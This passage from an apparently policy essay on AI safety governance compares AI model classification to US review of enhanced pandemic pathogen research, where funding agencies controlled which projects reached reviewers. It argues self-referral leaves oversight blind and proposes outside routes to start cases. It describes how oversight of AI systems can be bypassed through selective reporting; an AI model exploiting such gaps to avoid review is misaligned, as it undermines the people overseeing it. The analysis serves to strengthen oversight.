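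Two companies with excellent access to the evidence replaced a hard classification with a date. They could do that because they were dividing money, which can be split by date. Safety rules can't rely on a date alone, because the date doesn't determine when a model becomes dangerous. But the rules can set a fixed deadline for a ruling and apply the stricter safeguards if nobody has ruled by then.

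### The reviewers who saw three projects

American oversight of risky pathogen research is an example of a review body depending on others to send it cases. In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are germs that could spread widely and cause serious disease, and that scientists have made more transmissible or more harmful. A group of experts from across the department would weigh a project's risks and benefits before the government funded it.

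The agency that wanted to fund the research, usually part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), decided which projects the group would see. It referred a proposal only if it judged that scientists could be "reasonably anticipated" to create, use or transfer such a pathogen. The group reviewed only three projects in its first five years or so.

In a January 2023 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that HHS had given the funding agencies no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated". Different officials could read the phrase differently, so the department could not be sure it was reviewing all the research it should. The office recommended that HHS develop a standard and tell researchers, Congress and the public more about how the reviews worked.

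Three projects may have been about the right number, because few laboratories do this kind of work. But nobody could tell whether the review group had seen every case or only three out of, say, 30. The "plausible chance" that brings a launch under OpenAI's framework is a similar phrase, and company staff are the first to judge what is plausible.

Another report from the same month, by the department's inspector general, describes a project that the group did not see. NIH was funding EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that supported coronavirus research in Wuhan. NIH decided that the work was not reasonably anticipated to produce an enhanced pathogen, so it did not refer it. As a precaution, the grant required EcoHealth to tell NIH at once if an altered virus grew much better than the original. The inspector general found that NIH learned only from a progress report that this benchmark had been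 met, and that it did not follow up on that report until nearly two years after the report was due.

This case is good evidence that a numerical trigger does little if the only person who can see the number is also the one who has to report it, and nobody follows up on a late report. It is not evidence that the research caused the COVID-19 pandemic. The White House replaced the 2017 framework with a broader policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy too.

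The weak point in the pathogen system was the referral of cases, and a better-qualified group would not have fixed it. Suppose a panel on AI classification decides 95% of its cases correctly, but companies refer only one in five of the models they have misclassified. The panel will correct 19% of the mistakes. A panel that decided only 80% of cases correctly but saw every one would correct 80% of the mistakes.

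Other people therefore need to be able to start a case. Employees, outside testers with access to the model and a public authority are the obvious candidates, since each might notice something the others miss. It is harder to decide whether outside groups like The Midas Project should be able to. The Midas Project raised reasonable questions about GPT-5.3-Codex from public documents alone, but if any outside group could demand a ruling, a panel might spend its time on complaints from rivals and campaigners. The panel could deal with this by requiring outsiders to cite a specific rule and evidence that the company had broken it, and by publishing a short reason whenever it declined a case. The February complaint would have passed that test, and OpenAI would have had to defend its reading of "in conjunction with" to the panel as well as to a reporter.
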